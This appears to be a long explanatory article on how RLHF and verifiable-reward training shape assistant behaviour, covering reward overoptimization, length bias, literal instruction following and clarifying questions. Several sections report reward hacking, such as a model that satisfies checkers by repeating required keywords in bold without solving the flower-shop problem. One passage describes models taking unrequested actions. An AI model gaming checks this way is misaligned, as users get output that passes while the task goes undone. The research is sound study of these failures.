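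A team can check whether a reward model favors hedging regardless of the question by writing a direct answer and a hedged answer to several questions, some with clear answers and some without. The direct answer should score higher on the clear questions, and the hedged one on the others. If the hedged answer scores higher on both kinds, the reward model has learned to favor hedging as a style. The team can fix this by adding comparisons where the direct answer is better and by giving labelers an example of each kind alongside the rule on hedging.

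### Cases missing from the data

A different problem, the shortage of false-premise prompts mentioned earlier, probably caused InstructGPT's answer about eating socks after meditating. A reward model trained on few such prompts has to extrapolate from ordinary questions, where accepting the premise is nearly always better.

A team can have the reward model score two responses to the sock question, one that accepts the false premise and one that corrects it. If the acceptance scores higher, the comparisons need more prompts with false premises. If the correction scores higher, the reward model handles this prompt correctly, and the reinforcement learning stage may have had too few prompts like it.

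Ouyang and colleagues believed that adversarial data collection could greatly reduce both the hedging and the false-premise errors, though they didn't test this. In adversarial data collection, people search for prompts that make the model fail, and the team adds those prompts to the training data with labels. This finds gaps that nobody anticipated, but if every odd question in the new data had a false premise, the model might start disputing reasonable odd requests, such as the email to Socrates. The new prompts should therefore include some odd requests that the model ought to carry out.

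### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Even a fairly accurate reward model becomes less reliable as training optimizes harder for its scores. Each score can be thought of as the response's real quality plus an error, so training for high scores favors both quality and errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, a response's expected quality is half its score, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if, at the highest scores, error rises faster than the score. This can happen when training leads the model to responses unlike any that labelers compared. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable whether or not the model seeks a high score.

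Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimized against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. When they generated many responses and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the large model's score roughly followed

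d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

The usual remedies are to stop training earlier, strengthen the KL penalty, or collect new comparisons on the model's current responses. A team also needs to notice when the decline begins, which the reward itself won't show. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a way to detect it. The method trains a reward model whose internal representation keeps mainly the information that helps predict preferences, then measures how far each new response lies from the supervised model's responses in that representation. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward lay much farther away than normal ones.

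This should help catch strange responses, but it would probably miss an ordinary misreading. In the bee example, the supervised model already gives advice 62.5 percent of the time, so giving advice even more often wouldn't look unusual.

### Length as a substitute for quality

The most studied reward error is a preference for long responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference label doesn't record which qualities decided the choice, so a reward model has to infer them from patterns across many examples. Length is an easy pattern to find, and it helps predict labelers' choices because longer responses often contain more of what people want.

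Mao and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one 80 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the reward model quickly learned to favor length and got worse on pairs where the shorter response was better. Their method for prioritizing pairs raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6 to 55.8 percent.

Length bias can change which task a model does, as well as its style. Suppose 90 percent of labelers prefer the bee article to the advice, which should put the article's score 2.2 points higher, but the reward model also adds half a point for every 100 words. If the advice is 400 words longer, the article's lead shrinks to 0.2 points. With β at 0.5, training then raises articles from 37.5 to only 47 percent of responses, compared with 98 percent without the length bias. The lead disappears when the advice is about 440 words longer, and if the advice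 is longer still, training favors the misreading.

A team can test for length bias by comparing long and short versions of a response with the same content. Lu and colleagues did this with the same 9B models. The ordinary model favored one length in about three quarters of the pairs, while the CARP version was nearly even, at 48.0 percent.

Some methods are designed to remove the effect of length on the score altogether. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's representation into a part that determines the score and a part for irrelevant traits, such as length or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). During training, a second network learns to predict the reward from the irrelevant part, and the method adjusts the representation to make this difficult. The resulting reward models improved reinforcement learning on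 mathematics and dialogue.

### Repairs that move the fault

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One plausible reason is that qualifications add words, and a model penalized for length may drop them even when they are justified.

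The usual tests of a reward model wouldn't have caught this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a repair that works from one that shifts the bias to another trait or lowers real quality. This is true even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. A model trained on the repaired reward will produce different responses, and the harm may appear only in those. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing one of these problems.

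They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the repaired reward, or using it to pick the best of many responses from each, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the outputs. For a misreading, a team should also measure how often the model does the intended task. A length penalty could shorten the long guide to writing about bees without making the model write the article any more often.

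## How rewards for exact wording produce literal answers

A length penalty needs no labelers or reward model, because a program can count the tokens in a response. A program can also check many other things users ask for, such as a minimum number of words, a particular format or a phrase that must appear. Training on such checks makes models much better at meeting explicit requirements. But if the program checks nothing else, any response that meets the requirements earns the full reward, even if it ignores the rest of the request.

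### Passing every check

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁c₁(y) + w₂c₂(y) + … + wₙcₙ(y)

where cᵢ(y) is 1 if response y meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is how much that requirement counts. The prompt x determines which requirements the program checks, but nothing else in the prompt affects the reward.

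*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more pots for each 1-yuan price cut. It asks what price cut would maximize the daily profit, and what that profit would be. It also asks for at least 972 words, at least five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords, and at least six highlighted passages. The model responded by repeating the five required words in bold, over and over.

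A good response would explain that a cut of k yuan gives a daily profit of (40 − k)(20 + 25k), which is highest at k = 19.6, when the shop makes 10,404 yuan. This solution passes all four checks if it is long enough and includes the required words and highlighting, but the list of bold words also passes once it is long enough. Both responses get the same reward, so training on this reward doesn't favor the solution. The program could easily have checked for 19.6, but it checked only the four added requirements.

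The list can still become more common, because real solutions often fail a check and the list doesn't. Suppose that 2 percent of the starting model's responses are lists, which always pass, and the rest are real solutions, which pass all four checks 20 percent of the time. Let the reward be 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.1, lists rise from 2 to 9 percent of responses under the formula for the optimum. If the requirements are so hard that only 1 percent of real solutions pass, lists rise to 67 percent. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the list earns the same maximum reward as one that always gives a passing solution.

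Responses based on a misreading of the prompt can pass in the same way. If the bee prompt also asked for 300 words and three mentions of pollen, the advice on writing an article could easily meet both requirements.

### From IFEval to IFBench

Programs like these first became popular for testing models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a model used as a grader can be biased, whereas a program gives the same result every time.

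By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned its 25 types of instruction without learning to follow such instructions in general. They built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 other types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts add these requirements to real users' chatbot requests, and people checked that each combination made sense. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent.

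Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on each, and on FollowBench. FollowBench uses a model as the judge because some of its requirements, such as style, can't easily be checked by a program.

A high IFEval score doesn't mean the responses are good, and better training data can improve answers without improving the score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares several methods for selecting the best examples from a training set. These methods improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set worked best on IFEval.

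### Better compliance, worse answers

Given enough attempts, models can often meet requirements that they usually miss. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' success rates on IFEval rose by more than 20 percent when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. Reinforcement learning therefore has successful responses to reinforce, as it does when a model sometimes writes the bee article.

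Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, which had already had supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They attached up to several checkable requirements to ordinary requests, sampled a group of responses to each prompt, and reinforced those that met more of the requirements than the others in the group. None of the training requirements came from IFBench, although some came from IFEval. In a second version, they added a reward model trained on preferences. The table also gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges responses to general requests:

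| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gain on IFBench is impressive because the model had never practiced those requirements. Variety seems to have helped. Training on prompts with five or six requirements worked better than training on up to three, although IFBench prompts never have more than two. It also helped to vary the numbers in a requirement, such as the maximum number of sentences, more widely than the test did.

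The lower AlpacaEval score suggests that the training made the model's responses to ordinary requests worse. The model seems to have kept most of its abilities, since its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the model's responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts answered the request with the added requirements removed, and it rated the responses from before the training higher than those from after.

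That second result is partly unavoidable. One prompt asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Following that rule makes the summary worse, and a user who wants the alphabetical pattern should accept that. But AlpacaEval mostly consists of ordinary requests without such requirements, so the drop there is better evidence that the training did harm.

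A Qwen2.5 base model that had only this training shows even more starkly that a model can be very good at meeting stated requirements and almost useless as an assistant. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above Tülu, but just 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its poor results on other tests to the lack of any other post-training, so the checks didn't necessarily make it worse.

### Adding a preference reward

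The version with a preference reward works as follows. Let V be the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score for the response. The final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The researchers chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. In the flower-shop example, suppose each passed check earns 1 point, and the reward model gives the solution a high score and the list a low one. The list passes all four checks but loses 0.5 points for its low score, so it earns 3.5. A solution that passes all four checks gains 1 point for its high score and earns 5. A solution that is slightly too short but passes the other three checks earns 4, which still beats the list.

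A solution that fails two checks earns only 3, however good it is, which is less than the list earns. If a prompt has one requirement, an excellent response that misses it earns 0, while nonsense that meets it earns 0.5. The preference reward therefore reduces the incentive to write nonsense but doesn't remove it.

The fixed threshold is another weakness. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a score of 7 might be easy to reach on one prompt and nearly impossible on another. Comparing each response with the average for its own prompt would probably work better.

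The preference reward recovered about 84 percent of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model kept only 45 percent of its gain on IFEval and 24 percent of its gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good solution, which seems generous given how much of the IFBench gain was lost. Shorter training may explain some of the shortfall, since the mixed version trained for 1,100 steps and a typical run in the study trained for about 2,000.

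A model can also use a rubric to grade what a program can't. For the flower shop, it could check whether the response gives the right price cut and explains how to find it. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show whether a rubric would preserve more of the gain than a general preference score.

### Why developers may want literal models

Literal responses are sometimes the better ones. A developer who builds a product on a language model may send it the same carefully written prompt a million times and pass the output to another program. If the prompt asks for three fields and the model adds a fourth because it seems useful, the other program may crash. The developer would usually prefer a model that does exactly what the prompt says, even if it sometimes misses an obvious improvement.

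According to its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more freely. The main benefit is control, since one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unexpected behavior. However, prompts written for older models may stop working because GPT-4.1 is less inclined to infer unstated rules. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* warns that the model can take unclear instructions literally and produce incorrect results.

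Anthropic made a similar change with its Claude 4 models, which it trained to follow instructions more precisely. Customers who liked how earlier models went beyond the request might now have to ask for this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user didn't make, particularly at lower effort settings, so a user who wants the same formatting in every section needs to say so. Anthropic lists precision and predictable behavior among the advantages of this literalness, and describes Claude Sonnet 5 in almost the same words.

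Following instructions literally can cause problems in code review. A developer might tell a model to report only serious bugs because an older model reported too many trivial ones. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges too minor. The developer sees fewer bugs and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list in a separate step.

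Models can also do too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Anthropic recommends stating clear limits and explaining the reason for a request so that the model doesn't have to guess it.

Newer models are not always more literal. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes that model's reading of prompts as "literal and thorough", while *Using GPT-5.6* says the next model is better at inferring a user's underlying goal. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, but it still offers developers a prompt telling the model to treat "can you..." as a request for action. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear.

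Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes the same problem. If a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted Claude to make them. The guide includes one sample prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it hold back. Both companies therefore leave part of the decision to the developer, who knows more about the product's users.

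Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes its models' literalness to rewards for exact wording. The experiments with Tülu show that such rewards can make a model favor stated requirements over the task, but they don't explain why GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.8 interprets instructions literally.

### The same words from two speakers

How literally a model should take an instruction also depends on who gives it. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) with a game in which a speaker describes a structure and the model builds it from colored blocks. Some instructions leave out a color or a number. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, most people would assume those two should also be blue.

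The game has two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the natural guess is correct. Literal Lisa sometimes leaves out details by mistake, so the model can trust what she says but not what she seems to imply. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which lack a detail. The natural guess is right all 12 times for Pia but only 4 times for Lisa. After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how far to trust each speaker.

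The models needed no examples to make the natural guess. With Pia, GPT-5.1 made it 98 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89 percent. They adapted to Lisa less consistently. On the instructions where her omissions were likely to mislead, GPT-5.1 made the natural guess 79 percent of the time and Gemini 70 percent, while Claude stayed at 92 percent. On a scale from 1 to 4, all three rated their confidence lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

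In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and the model could ask one question for 5 points. Asking Pia was a waste, since the natural guess was always right. With Lisa, guessing earned on average

(4 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 12 ≈ −3.3 points

while asking and then building correctly earned 5. The best strategy was therefore to ask Lisa about missing details and never ask Pia. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 almost never asked either speaker, Gemini asked each of them about 12 questions, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average. People playing a version of the game in which nobody answered their questions still asked Lisa more often. Among the 40 who asked at least once, the rates were 37 percent of her instructions and 28 percent of Pia's.

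Lisa differs somewhat from a developer who wants literal responses, because she leaves details out by mistake. Bila and colleagues also used very simple instructions, and real conversations give more clues about what someone means. But the experiment shows why no single degree of literalness suits everyone. When Pia says "two blocks", she can mean two blue blocks, while the same words from Lisa can leave the color open. Training that always rewarded the natural guess would suit Pia but not Lisa, and training that never rewarded it would teach a model to miss what Pia leaves her listener to infer.

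### Choosing between checks and preferences

Checks work best when a requirement is explicit, a program can test it reliably, and nearly meeting it isn't good enough. If an application form cuts off text after 500 words, a program will enforce the limit better than a labeler estimating the length. Human preferences are better for deciding whether a response does the intended task, because a program usually can't distinguish an article about bees from advice on writing one.

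A general assistant needs both, and deciding how much each should count is difficult. Before training, a team could write a few sets of responses and agree on how to rank them. For the flower shop, a correct solution of 950 words should clearly beat a list of keywords that reaches 972. For a program that can read only one format, a readable answer in the wrong format may be worthless. If the combined reward ranks the responses differently than the team did, the team should change the weights before training makes the error more common. It could also withhold the reward for passing checks from any response that doesn't attempt the task.

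The preference part needs its own tests, since any bias in the reward model, such as favoring length, would carry into the mixture. The team should also test the trained model on ordinary requests that contain nothing a program can check. Tülu's IFEval score rose by 11 points while its responses to general requests got worse, and a team that looked only at IFEval would have missed the decline.

Comparisons meant to teach a model when to be literal should include the same request in different conversations. Labelers could prefer the response that does only what the words say when the person has repeatedly objected to additions, and the one that fills in obvious details when earlier messages show that the person expects this. Both the labelers and the reward model need access to those earlier messages, or the two preferences will look like disagreement about the same prompt.

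## Training a model to ask when an instruction is unclear

In the block-building game, asking Lisa about a missing detail earned more points than guessing, while asking Pia wasted points. The same comparison applies to any unclear request. Let q be the probability that the model's best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong answer, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. Guessing costs (1 − q)L on average and asking costs c, so asking pays when

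(1 − q)L > c

Suppose a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes and answering a question takes the user 1 minute. If the model's guess has probability q = 0.7 of being right, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, so the model should ask. At q = 0.95, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so it should answer without asking. The break-even point is q = 0.9. If a wrong answer wasted 100 minutes, the break-even point would be 0.99, and the model should ask even at q = 0.95.

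Many clarifying questions don't fully resolve the ambiguity. If the user's reply raises the probability of a right answer from q to q′, asking is worthwhile when (q′ − q)L > c. A vague request for "more context" may just lead the user to repeat the prompt. Then q′ equals q, and asking doesn't help, however unclear the prompt was.

The rule applies the value of information, a concept from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) asks only if the estimated value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting at once. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, and found that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned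 alternatives. A fixed confidence threshold needs retuning for each task because the break-even point depends on L and c.

### Why comparisons can teach guessing

In an ordinary comparison, the labeler judges only the model's next turn. A clarifying question can therefore look like an unfinished answer, because the labeler can't see what the model would have done with the user's reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that single-turn labels are why models so often assume one reading and answer without asking.

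Suppose 60 percent of labelers think the person who wrote the bee prompt wanted an article, and 40 percent think they wanted advice. The labelers compare the article with a response that asks which one the person wants. The first group prefers the article, so it wins 60 to 40 even if everyone in the second group prefers the question. Yet by the times given above, guessing wastes 4 minutes on average, while the question takes only 1. The question would delay each person in the majority by a minute and save each person in the minority 9 minutes, but a comparison counts every vote equally. A team can tell labelers to reward clarifying questions, but the labelers would still have to imagine the rest of the conversation.

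Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this effect in real preference data. They studied grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. Using 300 human conversations involving emotional support, English lessons or persuasion, they had models write the expert's next turn at each point. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". On average, the models' turns were 77.5 percent less likely than the human experts' to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, the human experts asked a clarifying question in about 3 percent of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never asked one.

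To see what training contributed, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, then trained it with DPO on a synthetic preference dataset. They mainly measured agreement, which is how closely the model matched the human expert in when it used these acts, corrected for chance. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on agreement, but agreement fell as DPO continued. In the preference data, 13.8 percent of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of rejected ones.

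This is weaker evidence that preference training makes models ask less. Clarifying questions made up under 1 percent of turns both before and after DPO, too few for the experiment to show a change in how often the model asked them. Acknowledgments became more common. Shaikh and colleagues also tested models trained on human preferences, and in those the three acts became less frequent, by an average of 12.1 percent with DPO.

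### Labels that include the next turn

Zhang and colleagues proposed double-turn labels. The labeler answers the model's question, sees its next response, and only then judges whether the conversation gave them what they wanted.

The researchers simulated this with short factual questions that several annotators had already answered, treating each different answer as what one user wanted. A model proposed six clarifying questions, and a second model, trained to act as the user, replied to each in line with the answer that user wanted. A third model, trained to use such replies, then answered the original question. Each clarifying question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users who wanted that answer, and ties went to the direct answer.

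This method would choose to ask about the bee prompt, because asking would satisfy everyone and writing the article would satisfy only 60 percent. If everyone wanted the article, the two responses would tie and the method would choose the article. The result differs from the labelers' vote because the method averages the outcomes for all users before it compares the responses. However, the tie rule adds almost no penalty for asking. In a large enough group, the method would choose a question over a direct answer even if the question helped only one user in a hundred.

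The researchers trained three models with DPO on these labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on the preferences of an existing reward model, which had learned from single-turn comparisons. The scores below measure the overlap between the models' answers and the answers users wanted:

| Base model | Always answers | Always asks, supervised only | Always asks, single-turn preferences | Always asks, double-turn labels |
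|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on single-turn preferences. Part of that gap may come from a difference in data, since the existing reward model was trained on general conversations, while the double-turn labels came from the same kind of factual question as the test. Scores also rose on questions with only one correct answer, which needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But the simulated user had access to the answer, so its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers rejected any reply that included the answer itself.

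Learning when to ask was much harder. One version of Llama 2 could either ask a question or answer directly. It asked 56 percent of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random. Its choices matched people's judgments about which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, barely more than the 52.1 percent for random choices. It was better at recognizing when a direct answer would be correct.

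### Rewarding the outcome of a conversation

Later methods look further ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by simulating the conversations that might follow it and averaging their results:

reward for a response = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

GPT-4o-mini simulates a user whose goal is hidden from the model being trained, and a judge model rates engagement. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and cost well.

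In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One response is a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another response asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. The program scores higher when the reward measures immediate helpfulness. Both responses score zero when it measures immediate task success, since the program is wrong and the other response contains no program. When the reward includes the simulated turns that follow, the response that asks questions scores much higher.

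Wu and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way improved task performance by a relative 18.5 percent on average over the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. With the best-performing training method on mathematics, for instance, correct solutions rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, and the pass rate on coding rose from 11 to 13 percent.

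Rewarding outcomes may teach a model very little about asking for clarification if it seldom asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model on questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. After supervised fine-tuning, the model never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, it asked on just 8.7 percent of ambiguous questions, probably because it had asked too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce asking.

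The researchers therefore added two rewards. The first is for knowing when to ask. It gives 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and takes away 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The second is for asking something useful:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

A fixed copy of the model computes these probabilities. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. When a model asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user only restated the question. A reply like that should produce almost no gain.

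With both rewards, the model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous questions but also on 26.0 percent of clear ones. Only 16 percent of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so about 61 percent of the model's clarifying questions would be needless. The method also requires people to label which training questions are ambiguous, so the model will learn their judgments.

All of these methods depend on simulated users, who tend to answer more clearly and patiently than real ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the user simulator before using it to train an agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps an ordinary simulator but degrades its messages before they reach the agent, to test whether training with a less ideal user helps.

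### Detecting an unclear request

To apply the asking rule, a model needs an estimate of q. A popular approach is for the model to generate several responses to the same prompt and ask the user only if the responses differ. This assumes that an unclear prompt will produce different responses.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B repeatedly write programs for versions of 378 tasks deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs. With 10 samples per task, the models wrote the same program every time for 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8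 to 61.6 percent.

Agreement between samples therefore doesn't show that a request was clear, or that the model read it correctly. One original MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest integer. On 23 to 55 percent of the underspecified tasks, all 10 programs were the same and wrong, which the researchers call "detrimental semantic collapse".

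If a model gives one reading a probability of 0.95, ten independent samples will all follow that reading 60 percent of the time. Training on comparisons can produce such lopsided probabilities even when people disagree. In the earlier bee calculation, 60 percent of labelers preferred the article, but with a β of 0.1 the trained model wrote one 97 percent of the time. Ten samples from that model would all be articles about three times in four, although 40 percent of labelers preferred the advice. Preference training is a plausible contributor to the collapse Richter and Papadakis observed, but they didn't test whether it was a cause.

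More samples help but are expensive. A team would need about 300 samples per task to be 95 percent confident of seeing any difference that arises at least 1 percent of the time. For Claude on MBPP, the researchers estimate that this would cost over $391, compared with $13 for 10 samples.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever GPT-4.1-mini's programs differ. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still far below the 75.8 percent on the original tasks. In 23 percent of cases, the programs agreed and the system returned a wrong one without asking. Some of its questions were also about the wrong issue. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the system will ask about empty lists and miss the larger mistake. Disagreement between samples is still a useful reason to ask, but agreement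 doesn't reliably show that the model has understood the task.

A team can instead learn from what users do next. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on chat logs to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user would next have to correct or clarify something. Its predictions were weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers still used them to decide when to prompt a small Llama model to ask the user a question. With this help, the Llama model scored 54 percent on their benchmark, while seven models without it averaged 23 percent. The comparison favors the method because the researchers used similar predictions to choose the benchmark's prompts.

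### Scoring the whole conversation

A model could achieve high accuracy by questioning users until nothing was left to guess, so accuracy alone doesn't measure how well it asks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, in which a simulated user has one of several possible intentions and the model can ask up to five questions. The model receives a reward of 1 for identifying the intention, minus penalties for the tokens it uses and for unhelpful questions.

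Regret is the difference between the reward of a reference planner and that of the model. The researchers also divide it by the planner's advantage over answering immediately. The result, normalized regret, is 0 for a model that does as well as the planner and 1 for a model that does no better than the best immediate answer. These are some of the results on factual questions:

| Model | Correct intention | Questions asked | Reward | Normalized regret |
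|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the intention equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions, which cancelled most of its benefit from asking. K2-Think V2's score is harder to interpret because its reward is so low mainly due to the many tokens it generated, which may have little to do with how long a user spends answering questions. The planner has an advantage over the models because it is given the benchmark's list of possible intentions, while they are given only the conversation.

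The models' rewards also depended on how the simulated user replied. Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward was 0.57 with cooperative replies, 0.43 with vague ones and 0.40 with contradictory ones. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.56 with cooperative replies to 0.49 with contradictory ones, and the model identified the user's intention almost as often with contradictory replies as with cooperative ones.

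*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a question more directly. It turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice.

### Questions, stated assumptions and several answers

People use an assistant to save effort, so they may resent having to answer its questions. The best evidence against this comes from the *CollabLLM* user study, in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, a model only prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. People using the trained model spent 10.4 percent less time than those using the original and 15.6 percent less than those using the prompted one. Their satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher than that of people using the original. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same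 questions over and over", and another that the trained one asked for information they had already given. The study may understate annoyance, because participants were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, whereas an ordinary user can give up.

The value of asking more questions also depends on how many requests are unclear. Wu and colleagues tested their model on reading questions labeled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on about 52.8 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3 percent for the original model, but also on 27.7 percent of the clear ones, up from 9.6 percent. Suppose a guess on an ambiguous request is right half the time, so that a good question saves 4 minutes after subtracting the time it takes to ask, while a needless one wastes 1 minute. If 10 percent of requests are ambiguous, the extra questions save about 15 minutes per 100 requests and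 waste about 16. If 20 percent are ambiguous, they save about 29 minutes and waste about 14.

A model can also answer and state its assumption. Suppose the statement takes 0.1 minutes to read and lets the user catch a mistake early, so that a wrong answer costs 4 minutes instead of 10. The average costs in minutes are then:

| Chance the guess is right | Guess silently | Guess and state the assumption | Ask |
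|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Asking is still best when the model is quite unsure, but stating the assumption is best in the other two cases. Stating it helps most when the user wouldn't otherwise notice the guess, such as when the model takes a figure from the wrong year of a table. It adds little to the bee article, since anyone who wanted advice would see at once that they got an article instead.

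Another option is to answer several readings at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between guessing, asking and giving several answers, using the reward

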